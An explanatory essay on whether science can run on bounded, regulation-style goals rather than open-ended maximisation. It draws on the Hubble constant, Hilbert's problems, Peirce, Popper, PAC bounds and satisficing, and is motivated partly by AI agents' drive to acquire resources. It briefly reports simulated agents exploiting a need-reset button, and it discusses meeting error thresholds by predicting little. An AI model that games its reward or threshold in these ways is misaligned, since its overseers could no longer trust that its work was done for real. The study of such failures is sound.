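# Whether scientific discovery can be framed as regulation rather than open-ended maximisation

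## What it means to regulate, to maximise, and to search without a target

Regulation means acting to keep a quantity at or near a target value, and stopping once it is there, as a thermostat does with the temperature of a room. Maximisation means pursuing ever more of a quantity, with no level that counts as enough. Scientific research looks more like maximisation, since hardly anyone expects a point at which people should stop adding to knowledge. Work on artificial intelligence (AI) safety gives a reason to ask whether research could instead run on goals that a researcher, human or machine, can complete. The answer depends partly on an older argument over whether anyone can plan a discovery at all.

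### One telescope, three kinds of goal

The Hubble Space Telescope has served both sorts of goal, and a third that fits neither description. One of its main jobs was to measure the Hubble constant, the rate at which the universe expands. Astronomers express it as the speed at which galaxies recede, in kilometres per second, for each megaparsec of distance (about 3.26 million light years). In the mid-1980s the telescope's planners set a goal of 10% accuracy. To reach 10% overall, Freedman, Madore and colleagues report in *Final Results from the Hubble Space Telescope Key Project*, the team chose enough nearby galaxies for calibration that the statistical error on each method's zero point would be only about 5%. They arrived at 72 ± 8, an error of about 11%, and published it as the project's final result.

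Astronomers kept measuring anyway. In *The Local Distance Network*, Casertano, Anand and colleagues (2025) combined many ways of measuring distance and got a Hubble constant of 73.50 ± 0.81, an error of 1.1%. The review *Distance-Ladder Measurements of the Hubble Constant* (2026) already covers what an error below 1% would require, starting with a zero point for the nearest distances accurate to about 0.5%.

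The extra precision revealed a disagreement. Other teams infer a value of 67.24 ± 0.35 from the oldest light in the universe and the standard cosmological model, which is 7.1 standard deviations from the value that Casertano and colleagues found. Astronomers call this disagreement the Hubble tension, and it may point to new physics. In October 2026, *TDCOSMO 2026* (2026) still put the most precise local value more than six standard deviations from the Planck satellite's result. The Key Project's range, 64 to 80, contains both values, so these measurements would not have shown the disagreement if everyone had stopped at 10%.

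Two researchers at the European Space Agency (ESA) used the telescope's archive differently. In *Identifying Astrophysical Anomalies in 99.6 Million Source Cutouts*, O'Ryan and Gómez (2025) began with three images of edge-on protoplanetary discs, the discs of gas and dust in which planets form, and trained a neural network to find more. The network also gave high scores to merging galaxies and to gravitational lenses, where the gravity of a near galaxy bends the light of a far one. O'Ryan and Gómez marked these as worth finding rather than as mistakes, retrained the network, and repeated the process until they had 375 labelled anomalies. They then checked the 5,000 highest-scoring images by eye. They found no previously unreported discs, but they reported 1,176 new anomalies in 19 classes. ESA's *1400 quirky objects found in Hubble's archive* (2026) gives a lower count of more than 800, with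 several dozen objects that fitted no class.

This is only partly a case of search without a target, because it started with one and was then steered by two people's sense of what looks odd. But once they had abandoned the discs, they had no number to reach or maximise.

### The formulas

Bich and Menatti (2025), in *Homeostasis and Health*, describe the standard model of regulation, which comes from cybernetics, the mid-century study of control in animals and machines. A device compares the current value of a quantity with a reference value, the setpoint, and any mismatch produces an error signal that starts corrective action. With x for the quantity and s for the setpoint, the simplest way to write this as a goal is a penalty to keep low:

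penalty = (x − s)²

The penalty is zero when x equals s and grows faster the further x moves from s in either direction. Moving from 10 units off to 9 cuts the penalty by 19 points, while moving from 1 unit off to 0 cuts it by only 1, so the last bit of accuracy is worth little effort. Once x exceeds s, increasing it further raises the penalty.

Many real regulators leave small deviations alone. The range around the setpoint within which no correction happens is the tolerance band. If the band extends a distance b on either side:

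penalty = 0, when |x − s| ≤ b

penalty = (|x − s| − b)², otherwise

A thermostat set to 20 degrees with b = 1 does nothing between 19 and 21. At 17 degrees, the temperature is 3 degrees off target, so the penalty is (3 − 1)² = 4. Pihlakas (2024), in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, used this pattern in a test for AI agents. The agent has a simulated body, and it loses points for hunger only when its food level falls below a lower threshold and for overeating only when the level rises above an upper one.

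For a maximiser the simplest formula is

reward = x

and here the slope is 1 everywhere. Bending the curve does not change much. With reward = log x each further unit brings less than the one before, but it always brings something. Even a reward with a ceiling, such as 1 − e^(−x), never reaches a point where more x stops helping. The squared penalty is the other way round: its best value, zero, is attainable, but its worst has no limit. Pihlakas points this out in *Research agenda for training aligned AIs*, and it means that one badly missed setpoint can outweigh everything else an agent cares about.

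Applying this to research takes some care because the quantity is usually an error. Suppose x is the percentage error on the Hubble constant and s is 10. The symmetric formula then penalises an error of 5% as much as an error of 15%, which is absurd. Setting s to 0 amounts to maximising precision, because no instrument reaches zero error and every improvement reduces the penalty. The Key Project had a one-sided band, with no penalty at or below 10% and a rising penalty above it.

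Someone might object that the whole contrast is empty, since an agent that keeps a penalty low is maximising the negative of that penalty. Formally this is right. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, treated an animal's reward as the amount by which an outcome meets its bodily needs, and proved that seeking such rewards is equivalent to seeking physiological stability. But rewards of this kind have an unusual sum. Let D₀ be the penalty at the start, D₁ the penalty after one step, and so on up to D_T. If each step's reward is the drop in penalty, the total is

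(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_(T−1) − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

No course of action can bring in more than D₀, whereas the total for reward = x has no such cap. The useful thing to ask about a goal is therefore whether some reachable state of the world leaves nothing further to gain. (That alone does not guarantee good behaviour: Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, gave simulated agents a capped reward and a button that reset their needs, and nearly all of them failed to learn the task.)

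### Two proposals for research

A bounded goal is one that an agent can meet in full, after which it gains nothing by pursuing it further. The two main candidates for research are a finite list of questions and an error threshold. With a list, the quantity is the number of questions still open, the setpoint is zero, and work ends with the last answer. With a threshold, researchers compare a theory's predictions with observations and work on the theory only while the error exceeds a fixed tolerance. Unlike a finished list, which stays finished, the threshold behaves more like the thermostat, because work resumes whenever a new observation raises the error above the tolerance.

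The main reason to want either is a worry about AI agents. An agent that can always use more knowledge always has a reason to gather more computers, money and energy. That reason may be weaker for an agent that can finish. In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, a post about agents in general rather than science, Pihlakas expects an agent whose targets are all met to stay idle instead of looking for further improvements.

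Both proposals need a stopping rule, a condition fixed in advance under which the inquiry ends, and the choice of condition matters. Before the kilogram could be defined by the Planck constant, a basic number of quantum physics, physicists had to measure that constant precisely enough. According to NIST, the US standards agency, the rule required three experiments with uncertainties below 50 parts per billion and one below 20. Three came in below 20. The kilogram is now defined by a fixed numerical value of the constant, as the BIPM, the international bureau of weights and measures, explains, so this value has no error left to reduce. Although the experiments met the condition on precision, the BIPM records that the eight results available in 2017 were not statistically consistent, meaning that they differed by more than their stated uncertainties would predict.

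The Hubble tension raises a harder problem for the error threshold. Two estimates of the same constant differ by about 6, which is the kind of error that should prompt research, but researchers cannot detect it if their uncertainty is 8. The tolerance has to be tight enough to expose the errors that would justify tightening it, and it is hard to see how anyone could know in advance how tight that is.

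### Why there are three options

It is tempting to treat any failure of fixed targets as a point in favour of maximising. The archive search suggests otherwise. Suppose O'Ryan and Gómez had kept to protoplanetary discs. With the goal "find ten new ones and stop" they would have come back with none, and with the goal "find as many as possible" they would also have come back with none. Part of the trouble, on their account, was the data, since observations of such discs are rare in the filter they used. Wanting more discs would not have changed that. (The bounded goal might even have been the worse of the two, because a searcher who never reaches ten never gets to stop.)

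Giving up discs as the measure of success helped. A maximiser's measure is just as fixed as a regulator's. Open-ended search has no final target and keeps producing things that are new and can be learned from, so it does without both the regulator's setpoint and the maximiser's fixed quantity. An argument against planning therefore counts against both regulation and maximisation, and anyone who wants to defend maximisation needs a further argument.

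Open-ended search arguably maximises novelty, and novelty search, a family of algorithms that reward behaviour for differing from past behaviour, comes close to putting this into practice. But what counts as novel changes during the search, because a finding is no longer new once it has been made. O'Ryan and Gómez likewise changed what counted as an anomaly as they went along.

It is also not obvious that curiosity is open-ended. Pihlakas lists novelty among the goals that should have a target range, and in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* compares it to an appetite, since a person can have enough of it for one day and want more the next. The amount wanted at any moment would then be limited, even though the total over a lifetime would not be. *Boredom-Driven Curious Learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients* instead treats homeostatic motives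 as those that draw an organism towards predictable states, and curiosity as one of the motives that push it out of them. In that paper's algorithm the two work together, because knowledge of the comfort zone prompts exploration outside it, which in turn widens the zone.

### Projects, researchers and science as a whole

Whether research can be regulation depends on whether it is the work of a single project, a whole science, or an individual agent. The Key Project had a stated precision to reach and it ended, while the science around it continued. An agent, whether a person or an AI system, can finish one bounded project after another and always have a reason to start the next. A record of finished projects is therefore weak evidence that the agent's own goal is bounded.

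The worry about resources concerns agents, whereas losing discoveries is mostly a worry for science as a whole. The Hubble tension was still found after the Key Project stopped at 10% uncertainty, but only because others carried on. One can consistently want AI agents to take on bounded projects, with people choosing what comes next, within a science that has no final target.

A field that goes from 10% to 1.1% and then plans for less than 1% could be maximising precision, or it could be regulating towards a setpoint that it keeps changing. Bodies often do the latter, and Bich and Menatti trace a series of terms for it. In rheostasis, a word that the biologist Nicholas Mrosovsky introduced in 1990, the usual mechanisms defend a level, but the level itself changes over time. A feverish body holds a higher temperature, which makes it less hospitable to pathogens, and a hibernating mammal holds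 a lower one. In allostasis, the body also adjusts its reference values ahead of a demand it has learned to expect. Bich and Menatti conclude that an organism maintains its ability to go on living in changing conditions, and that stable values are at most a means to this.

The comparison with fever is limited, because a fever ends and the temperature comes back down, whereas the precision that astronomers ask for has only increased. If every success tightens the target, the long-run behaviour is that of a maximiser, and the setpoints only divide it into stages. The stages might still be useful, since after each one someone can decide not to begin the next.

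Some physiologists doubt that the body has setpoints for things like weight. They prefer to speak of settling points, where a quantity converges on a value because several processes act on it, without any mechanism that targets that value. The 1.1% could well be a settling point, produced by telescope time, funding and the number of usable supernovae. Bich and Menatti restrict their own account to organisms and to partnerships as close as that between a host and its microbes, because it requires regulatory mechanisms that operate across all the parts. They leave other collectives to be examined case by case. A project team with a plan and an error budget plausibly has such mechanisms. It is much less clear that science as a whole has anything that could measure its distance from a target and then halt the work.

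## Science as answering a finite list of questions

A researcher can finish with a question once it has an answer, so a finite list of questions is attractive as a bounded goal. The American philosopher Charles Peirce described all inquiry in much this way in *The Fixation of Belief* (1877). He held that doubt is an uneasy state that people struggle to leave, while belief is a calm state in which they are content to stay. He compared doubt to the irritation of a nerve and its effect to a reflex. The struggle starts with doubt and ends when the doubt does, and Peirce saw no purpose in arguing on after everyone is convinced. In control terms, doubt is the error signal, and inquiry works to bring it to zero.

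Peirce saw that this regulator is flawed because it switches off when a person stops doubting, whether or not the belief is true. A friend once begged him not to read a certain newspaper in case its fallacies changed his mind about free trade, and Peirce admitted that people who protect their beliefs in this way may be perfectly comfortable. He expected the method to fail in practice, because such people keep meeting others who think differently and eventually wonder whether those others might be right. A goal of removing doubt therefore needs a rule about how to remove it. Peirce's rule was the method of science, which he defined as letting beliefs be determined by something that human opinion cannot affect.

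Peirce is also difficult to cite in support of giving a researcher a list of questions. He denied that writing a question down is enough to start an inquiry, which requires "a real and living doubt". He also ridiculed Francis Bacon's plan to finish physical science in a few years by filling in forms and crossing off whatever experiments had disproved. Peirce's account supports regulating one inquiry at a time.

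### What it takes to finish a question

In his 1958 paper *Questions*, C. L. Hamblin proposed that knowing a question means knowing what would count as an answer to it. The possible answers exclude one another and together cover every case, so an inquiry is complete when the inquirer has ruled out all but one.

Information theory supplies a quantity to regulate. If the inquirer gives the n possible answers the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the remaining uncertainty in bits is

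H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

A question with eight equally likely answers starts with an uncertainty, H, of 3 bits. A yes-or-no test removes at most one bit on average, so three tests that each halve the remaining answers will find the right one and reduce H to zero. The inquirer can gain at most 3 bits from this question, so answering it is a bounded goal.

At least one machine has worked much like this. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a robot that studied the functions of genes in yeast. Adam held competing hypotheses in logical form, chose experiments that would distinguish between them, ran those experiments with laboratory robotics, and revised the hypotheses' probabilities. King credits Adam with the first novel scientific knowledge that a machine discovered autonomously through such cycles, but in a narrow and highly structured domain. One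 would expect the method to work in such a domain, because it requires someone to be able to write out the possible answers.

### Hilbert's problems

The best-known list of this kind comes from mathematics. In 1900 the German mathematician David Hilbert gave a lecture in Paris on the problems he thought the new century should take up, and the published version contained 23. They did steer the field. Hermann Weyl, a former student of his, later wrote that anyone who solved one joined the "honors class" of mathematicians. (The Clay Mathematics Institute followed the example in 2000 with its seven Millennium Prize Problems, which AI systems began to resolve in 2026.)

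Some of the problems ended in the way Hamblin's scheme describes. The third was, in effect, whether two solids with flat faces and equal volume can always be cut into matching pieces, and Max Dehn soon showed that they cannot. Others ended less neatly. The first was whether any set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. By 1963 Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen had shown between them that the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor disprove that such a set exists.

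The tenth problem on David Hilbert's 1900 list asked for a procedure to decide whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no such procedure exists. Nobody could have proved this in 1900, because mathematicians had no exact definition of a procedure until the 1930s. That definition was a stepping stone to the proof, but it was not on the list. The 23rd problem called for a programme of work, the further development of the calculus of variations. It has no set of possible answers, so nobody can ever cross it off.

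Hilbert had allowed for results like Matiyasevich's. He said that mathematicians could settle a problem either by answering it or by proving that it had no solution. His list gave mathematicians a direction, but he never meant them to stop once they had finished it. In the same lecture he said that a branch of science is alive as long as it offers plenty of problems, and that a shortage of them is a sign of its end.

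### Answers that breed questions

If Immanuel Kant was right, Hilbert need not have worried about science running out of questions. Kant wrote in 1783 that every answer given on empirical grounds raises a new question that also needs an answer. He had in mind questions such as the size and age of the world, but he also thought there would always be more to discover in mathematics and natural science.

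The philosopher Nicholas Rescher turned the remark into a principle. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicholas Rescher*, each newly answered question adds to science a presupposition for at least one more open question. A presupposition is something that has to be true for a question to have a true answer. *The problem of future knowledge* (Rescher, 2012) gives the example that nobody can ask about the half-life of californium without the concept of californium. Rescher also describes how Louis Pasteur, while studying chicken cholera, accidentally inoculated some chickens with a weak culture. They fell ill and recovered, and later survived a dose that would have killed an ordinary chicken. Their survival raised a question that Pasteur could not have listed beforehand.

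Some arithmetic shows how much depends on the words "at least one". Suppose a list starts with N questions, and each answer adds m new ones on average. The total number to answer is

N + mN + m²N + … = N / (1 − m), when m is below 1

Suppose each answer raises an average of m new questions. A list of ten questions then takes 20 answers to clear if m = 0.5, and 100 if m = 0.9. At m = 1, the number of answers needed grows without limit. Rescher's principle puts m at 1 or more, so on his view the list never empties.

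But m depends on which questions the list admits. Any answer invites another "why?", and if every "why?" counts, Rescher is right, though this needn't trouble anyone. If only questions worth answering count, m could well fall below 1. Peirce believed that the worth of new findings does decline. In a passage that Rescher quotes, Peirce recalls that the early chemist William Wollaston made discoveries of the greatest importance with a few test tubes on a tea tray, while a thousand chemists with elaborate equipment could no longer make discoveries as interesting. Suppose every answer raises two questions, each worth 80% as much as the question before it, and nobody pursues a question worth less than a tenth of the original. Each question in the tenth generation is worth 10.7% of the original and each in the eleventh 8.6%, so the total is finite, at 2,047 questions including the original.

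Rescher thinks Peirce was wrong about this, because new concepts keep appearing and a small change in the data can require a large change in theory. The Hubble tension may turn out to be an example, since it came from remeasuring the Hubble constant more precisely. Nobody can say in advance which small question will lead to a large change, so a rule that drops questions with low expected value will sometimes drop important ones.

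Rescher (2009) concedes in *The Reach of Ignorance* that people can in principle readily determine whether their knowledge answers the questions now before them, though they can never establish that it will answer the questions that grow out of these. He also allows that some fields are finite, such as the contents of Boston's telephone directory for 1995, but never a natural science such as physics. A bounded project only needs a way to determine whether its current questions have been answered. The fact that answers raise new questions therefore defeats the claim that science could be finished, but does little harm to a finite list if the new questions are recorded elsewhere.

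Scientists could empty their list of questions and still have more to discover. In *The problem of future knowledge*, Rescher imagines scientists who have answered every question they can ask, and says that this might reflect only "a deficiency of imagination".

### Questions that nobody can word yet

Karl Popper gave an argument that seems to go further. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he attacked theories, Marx's among them, that claim to foresee the course of history. McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, follows Popper's own summary, which has two premises and three conclusions:

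1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history to set beside theoretical physics.
5. So historicism, which needs such a theory, collapses.

McDonough uses Thomas Malthus to illustrate the step to the third line. Malthus predicted mass starvation because he could not know what people would later learn about producing food and controlling population.

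Only the second premise matters for a list of questions. Popper defended it by saying that if knowledge grows at all, people cannot know today what they will know only tomorrow. He accepted that this was not a proof. According to naimisha_forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?*, he said he had proved elsewhere that no scientific predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

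Popper was writing about answers, but his point also applies to questions, because asking one requires concepts. Rescher observes that Caesar could not have known that his sword contained tungsten, because nobody yet had the concept of tungsten. He adds that scientists a generation ago could not have asked most of the questions scientists work on today. If so, a list drawn up now leaves out questions that nobody yet has the concepts to ask.

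Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's premise is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later and do not know now, then nobody knows it now, but it does not follow that there will be any. By the same reasoning, a professor could tell a class that they will get some exam questions wrong because they can't know the answers to questions whose answers they don't know. The objection seems logically right. But its author would also bet that unknown discoveries will shape history, and that bet is enough for the argument about the list. The premise is very strong as an induction from the past, even if it fails as a proof.

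A better defence of the list is that writing down a question, such as "what is the mass of this particle?", does not require predicting its answer. People can also word some questions long before they can answer them. Mises Wire mentions people who foresaw television at the start of the twentieth century without knowing how to build a set. Hilbert's tenth problem took 70 years to solve, and for more than the first 30 the concept needed for its solution did not exist. Popper's argument therefore refutes only the claim that today's list is the last one science will need.

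The need for new concepts may be a more practical obstacle for machines. King writes that a scientist "can discover only what its language enables it to represent". In the 1970s and 1980s, Douglas Lenat used his programs AM and EURISKO to explore how a computer might generate its own concepts and rules of thumb. King still considers it an unresolved challenge for a machine to change its own language and invent concepts its designers did not specify.

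### Answers that nobody has thought of

Even a well-worded question can mislead if its list of possible answers is incomplete. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of the theory that was later accepted, although the evidence they had supported it about as well as the theory they chose. His main cases are nineteenth-century theories of inheritance. On his reading, Charles Darwin assumed that the parent's body sends material to the offspring, and did not consider that the two might be alike because both develop from the same hereditary material. August Weismann did see this, but he assumed that the material is divided among the cells as the body develops, and missed the possibility that every cell receives a full copy.

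Peirce tells a story about Johannes Kepler that fits the pattern, though Peirce used it to make a different point. He says Kepler tried 22 hypotheses about the path of Mars and found the right orbit only after running out of other ideas. An inquirer with a finite list of curves and a rule for choosing the best would have stopped sooner and chosen the wrong one.

One obvious repair is to add "none of these" to the possible answers. The set is then complete by construction, but the uncertainty formula no longer gives a usable result. Suppose an inquirer gives answers A and B a probability of 45% each and "none of these" the remaining 10%, and will stop when one answer reaches 95%. An experiment comes out in a way that had a 90% chance if A is true and a 1% chance if B is. By Bayes' rule the new probability of A is

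(0.9 × 0.45) / (0.9 × 0.45 + 0.01 × 0.45 + q × 0.10)

where q is the chance of that result if the truth is something nobody has thought of. With q = 0.1 the probability of A rises to 96.5% and the inquiry ends. With q = 0.9 it rises only to 81%, and the inquiry goes on. Nobody can calculate q, because "none of these" makes no predictions. The philosopher Wesley Salmon suggested comparing only the named hypotheses with each other, which here favours A over B by 90 to 1 whatever q may be. That tells the inquirer which answer on the list is best. It leaves open whether the list was any good.

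Some philosophers reply that science now has far more people and better methods than in Darwin's day, so past failures are a poor guide. Stanford answers that peer review and competition for grants may have made scientists more conservative about which theories they explore. It is hard to say who is right, because nobody can count the alternatives that scientists are missing now. The ordinary sciences survive the problem by reopening questions, which a finished list does not allow.

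### How much ether does the earth drag along?

Around 1890 most physicists believed that light travels as a wave in the ether, a medium filling all space, and many wanted to know how the earth's motion affects the ether. Each possible answer can be written as a value of f, the fraction of the earth's velocity that the ether near the ground shares. In Augustin Fresnel's theory, f is 0 in the open air, so the earth moves through a stationary ether. In George Stokes's theory, f is 1 at the surface, so the ether there moves with the earth. Any value in between was also possible.

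In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley split a beam of light, sent the halves along two paths at right angles, and turned the apparatus. If the ether stood still, the pattern of light and dark fringes should have moved by

shift = 2Lv² / (λc²)

Here L is the length of each path, about 11 metres, v is the earth's orbital speed of 30 kilometres per second, λ is the wavelength of the light and c is its speed. The predicted shift is about 0.4 of a fringe width. With partial dragging, it becomes 0.4 × (1 − f)². Michelson and Morley found less than a twentieth of the full shift and probably less than a fortieth, which put f above roughly three quarters.

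Observations of the stars suggested a different value of f. The stars' apparent positions shift slightly over the year as the earth changes direction, and the simplest explanation in the wave theory was that the ether stood still, making f zero. Stokes had explained the shift with a moving ether, but Hendrik Lorentz argued in 1886 that the flow this required was impossible on Stokes's own assumptions. The evidence now seemed to exclude every value of f, but Hamblin's scheme requires that one remain possible.

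George FitzGerald in 1889 and Lorentz in 1892 defended f = 0 by proposing that objects shrink slightly in the direction of their motion, just enough to cancel the shift. In 1905 Albert Einstein's special theory of relativity got the same results without giving the ether any state of motion, and he called the ether superfluous. The question had presupposed a medium for the earth to drag, and physicists gradually stopped asking it.

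Nuel Belnap and Thomas Steel, in *The Logic of Questions and Answers* (1976), call a reply that denies a question's presupposition a corrective answer. A stopping rule can allow for such replies if the work ends when every question has been either answered or withdrawn, but it is hard to decide when to withdraw one. Lorentz believed in an ether for the rest of his life, and his theory agreed with Einstein's on the experiments of the day, so no measurement required physicists to withdraw the question. Someone keeping the list could have recorded "f = 0" as the answer instead. The number of open questions would have fallen by one either way, although only withdrawing the question changed how physicists think about space and time.

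### A list that someone keeps refilling

All these objections depend on the list being fixed. It could instead be finite at any given time but revised periodically. Each revision would add new questions, reword old ones to fit new concepts, and drop questions like the one about the ether. Astronomers in the United States do something like this about every ten years, when a national survey sets priorities for the coming decade. This looks like the best version of the proposal, because it no longer implies that science will end, only that each round of work will.

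Somebody has to add questions to the list, and counting the questions doesn't help decide which to add. A regulator that wants as few open questions as possible does best by adding none, as in Peirce's example of his friend and the newspaper. A maximiser that wants to answer as many questions as possible will add easy ones forever. Neither has any reason to prefer an important question to a trivial one.

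If people add the questions, they need a standard for choosing them. Picking the ten best from a set of proposals is a bounded task, even though it involves looking for the best, but it doesn't determine when to stop making new lists. A committee could agree to stop once no proposal is worth its cost, but that rule would depend on somebody having thought of the good proposals, which is Rescher's worry about imagination. So the unbounded part of science has moved into the choice of questions. People can still stop between rounds, as they can with a setpoint that keeps moving.

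The value of this framing depends on whether people keep choosing the questions. King writes that an AI scientist "must move from knowledge to questions" and that a system that cannot do so is only a tool. He grades such systems from 0 to 5, with higher grades for those that need people less. At level 3, the system runs experiments and revises its model within a question that people have fixed. At level 4, it forms subsidiary questions inside a broad domain that people have set, and at level 5 it identifies the important problems itself. King reported in August 2026 that existing systems rarely decide which scientific problems are important, and that human scientists were still better at distinguishing important questions from merely tractable ones.

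*Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (Shahhosseini, Marioriyad et al., 2025) calls the search for scientific ideas inherently open-ended. The methods it surveys mostly recombined known concepts or explored within them, and seldom changed the concepts themselves. The survey predates the AI results of 2026, so it may understate what current systems can do.

A renewed list could stop being finite at Level 4. Someone asks one question about a disease, the system breaks it into a thousand smaller ones, and each of those leads to more. The system can limit this by admitting a subsidiary question only if its answer could change the probabilities of the answers to the main one. If the main question starts with 3 bits of uncertainty, all the subsidiary questions together can be expected to reduce it by at most 3 bits. However, this rule can exclude valuable questions. Had Pasteur's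 main question been which microbe causes chicken cholera, a system following the rule would have had little reason to ask why some of the chickens survived.

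## Science as keeping predictive error below a threshold

If science aims to keep predictive error below a threshold, nobody has to think of the questions beforehand, because work on a theory resumes when new observations push its error above the threshold. Researchers can also use learning theory to calculate in advance how much data a chosen accuracy requires. But a researcher can often keep error low without discovering anything.

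### The price of being accurate enough

In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant gave "accurate enough" an exact meaning. In his framework, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a learner studies examples that come with the right answers and then picks a rule for answering further examples. Two numbers define success: ε is the highest acceptable error rate, and δ is the acceptable chance of ending up with a rule worse than that. Suppose the learner has a finite set H of hypotheses, one of which is true, and always picks one that fits every example so far. Schapire and Mittal (2013), in *COS 511*, show that the learner succeeds if the number of examples, m, satisfies

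m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

where |H| is the number of hypotheses and ln is the natural logarithm.

*Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009) gives a short proof. A hypothesis with an error rate above ε fits m random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). At most |H| hypotheses are that bad, so the chance that any of them fits all the examples is at most |H| × e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the bound.

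With 2^20 hypotheses (about a million) and δ = 0.01, the two logarithms are 13.9 and 4.6. The learner then needs 18.5 / 0.05, or about 370 examples, at ε = 0.05, and about 18,500 at ε = 0.001. Doubling the number of hypotheses adds only 14 examples at ε = 0.05, whereas halving the tolerance doubles the number required, and no finite number of examples guarantees zero error. A better learning algorithm can't avoid this in general. In *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, Hanneke (2015) proved an upper bound that matches, up to constant factors, the known lower bounds, which also grow in proportion to 1/ε.

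So a researcher can work out a stopping rule before seeing any results, which they couldn't do with only a list of questions. The rule assumes that one of the hypotheses is true, but scientists have often failed to think of the right theory. One partial remedy is to admit every hypothesis that a computer program can express, and to require more examples for longer programs. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) gives a bound of this kind. For programs 20 bits long, it raises the 370 examples to about 500, a modest increase given that the researcher no longer has to fix the list of hypotheses. This still excludes any hypothesis that the programming language can't express.

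If no hypothesis is exactly true, many more examples are needed. The bound in *Lecture-06*, notes from the Indian Institute of Science, replaces 1/ε with 1/(2ε²), which raises the requirement for the same two tolerances to about 3,800 and 9.6 million examples. The guarantee is also weaker, namely that each hypothesis's measured error is close to its true error. If the best available theory is wrong 8% of the time, no amount of data will bring the error down to 5%, so a researcher with that threshold can never stop.

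Replication also requires more data. *The Sample Complexity of Replicable Realizable PAC Learning* (2026) considers learners that must usually reach the same hypothesis when they repeat the work on fresh data. For some sets of hypotheses, the number of examples must grow roughly as (1/ε)(ln|H|)^(3/2), whereas the ordinary bound has ln|H| in place of (ln|H|)^(3/2).

The assumption that fits science worst is probably that new examples are drawn at random from the same source as the old ones. Physicists deliberately study higher energies and fainter galaxies, where the guarantee no longer applies. The guarantee also covers only the average error. A theory that fails in every case of some rare kind can still pass at ε = 0.05 if that kind makes up 4% of the examples, although a scientist would probably want to study those cases first.

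### What accepting a near-best option saves

Satisficing means accepting the first option that is good enough, which can greatly shorten a search. *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (Russo and Van Roy, 2018) studies it in bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. In the paper's simplest example, each of K options has a fixed reward between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. After t tries, an agent has at most a t/K chance of having found the best option, so finding the best of a million options takes about half a million tries on average. An agent that accepts the first reward of at least 1 − ε needs only 1/ε tries on average. For ε = 0.05 that is 20 tries, whether there are a thousand options or a billion.

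Finding a good enough option also takes less information than finding the best one. Identifying the best of a million options takes about 20 bits, and more as the number of options grows. Identifying the first option in the top 5% takes about 5.7 bits, however many options there are.

Russo and Van Roy also considered an agent that discounts later rewards, so that a reward t steps away counts for α^t of its value. They added up how far the discounted rewards fall short of the best possible. With infinitely many options, Thompson sampling, a standard algorithm that picks each option with the probability that it is the best, never tries the same one twice. Its total shortfall is 1/(2(1 − α)), while the satisficing version's is at most 1/√(1 − α). When α = 0.99, these are 50 and at most 10.

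A rough calculation shows where the 10 comes from. Searching for an option within ε of the best adds at most 1/(2ε) to the total loss. Keeping that option afterwards adds ε/2 per step on average, or at most ε/(2(1 − α)) altogether. The sum of these two bounds is smallest when ε = √(1 − α), which is 0.1 here, and each bound is then 5. With α = 0.9999, the best tolerance is only 0.01. A more patient agent should tolerate less, and one that cared equally about all future times would have a tolerance of zero.

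In this model, then, a maximiser satisfices when time is short. That is a good argument for satisficing in a project with a deadline, but a poor one for satisficing in science as a whole, which has no obvious deadline. The agent in the example also knows that no reward exceeds 1, so it can tell how close it is to the maximum. Scientists can't tell this because nobody knows how well the best possible theory would predict.

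### Predicting very little

A researcher can meet an error threshold without doing science in at least three ways: by predicting little, by staying where everything is predictable, or by setting the tolerance so wide that anomalies disappear. Karl Popper's work bears on the first. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963) he pointed out that a forecast of rain on Friday and sunshine on Saturday has more content than a forecast of rain on Friday alone, and is less likely to be true for exactly that reason. For any two claims a and b,

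content(a and b) ≥ content(a)

probability(a and b) ≤ probability(a)

A theory that makes 100 independent claims, each 99% likely to be right, has only a 37% chance of being right about all of them. Popper concluded that science cannot aim at both rich content and high probability, and he chose content. Someone who only wants to avoid being wrong would choose high probability, and could achieve it by predicting that the Hubble constant lies between 0 and 1,000.

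A better score can partly fix this. Suppose the researcher must give a probability for every possible result, and the penalty is the surprise, −log₂ p, where p is the probability given to the result that occurs. Spreading the probability evenly over 1,000 whole numbers gives a surprise of about 10 bits if the result is among them, while spreading it over 16 gives 4 bits. With a threshold of 5 bits, the vague forecast would fail and the sharper one would pass.

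An error threshold only works if someone other than the researcher decides what to predict, because a researcher who is free to choose can meet the threshold by predicting things that hardly vary. Measurement projects with a precision target meet this condition, since the target specifies the quantity to be measured.

### The dark room

Neuroscientists and philosophers have argued for years about this last possibility in animals. The neuroscientist Karl Friston holds that living things act to keep their surprise low by keeping low a quantity called free energy, which is an upper limit on surprise. Critics ask why animals don't then find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, discuss the puzzle as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher.

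Friston, the physicist, answers that surprise depends on what the agent expects. A dark room has a low H(s), the average unpredictability of the sensations s, but what matters to the agent is H(s | m), the average surprise given its model m. Suppose an animal's model gives darkness a probability of 1% and divides the other 99% evenly among 16 outdoor scenes. Each look at the dark then gives 6.6 bits of surprise and each look outdoors about 4, so the animal leaves the room, whereas one that evolved to live in caves would stay.

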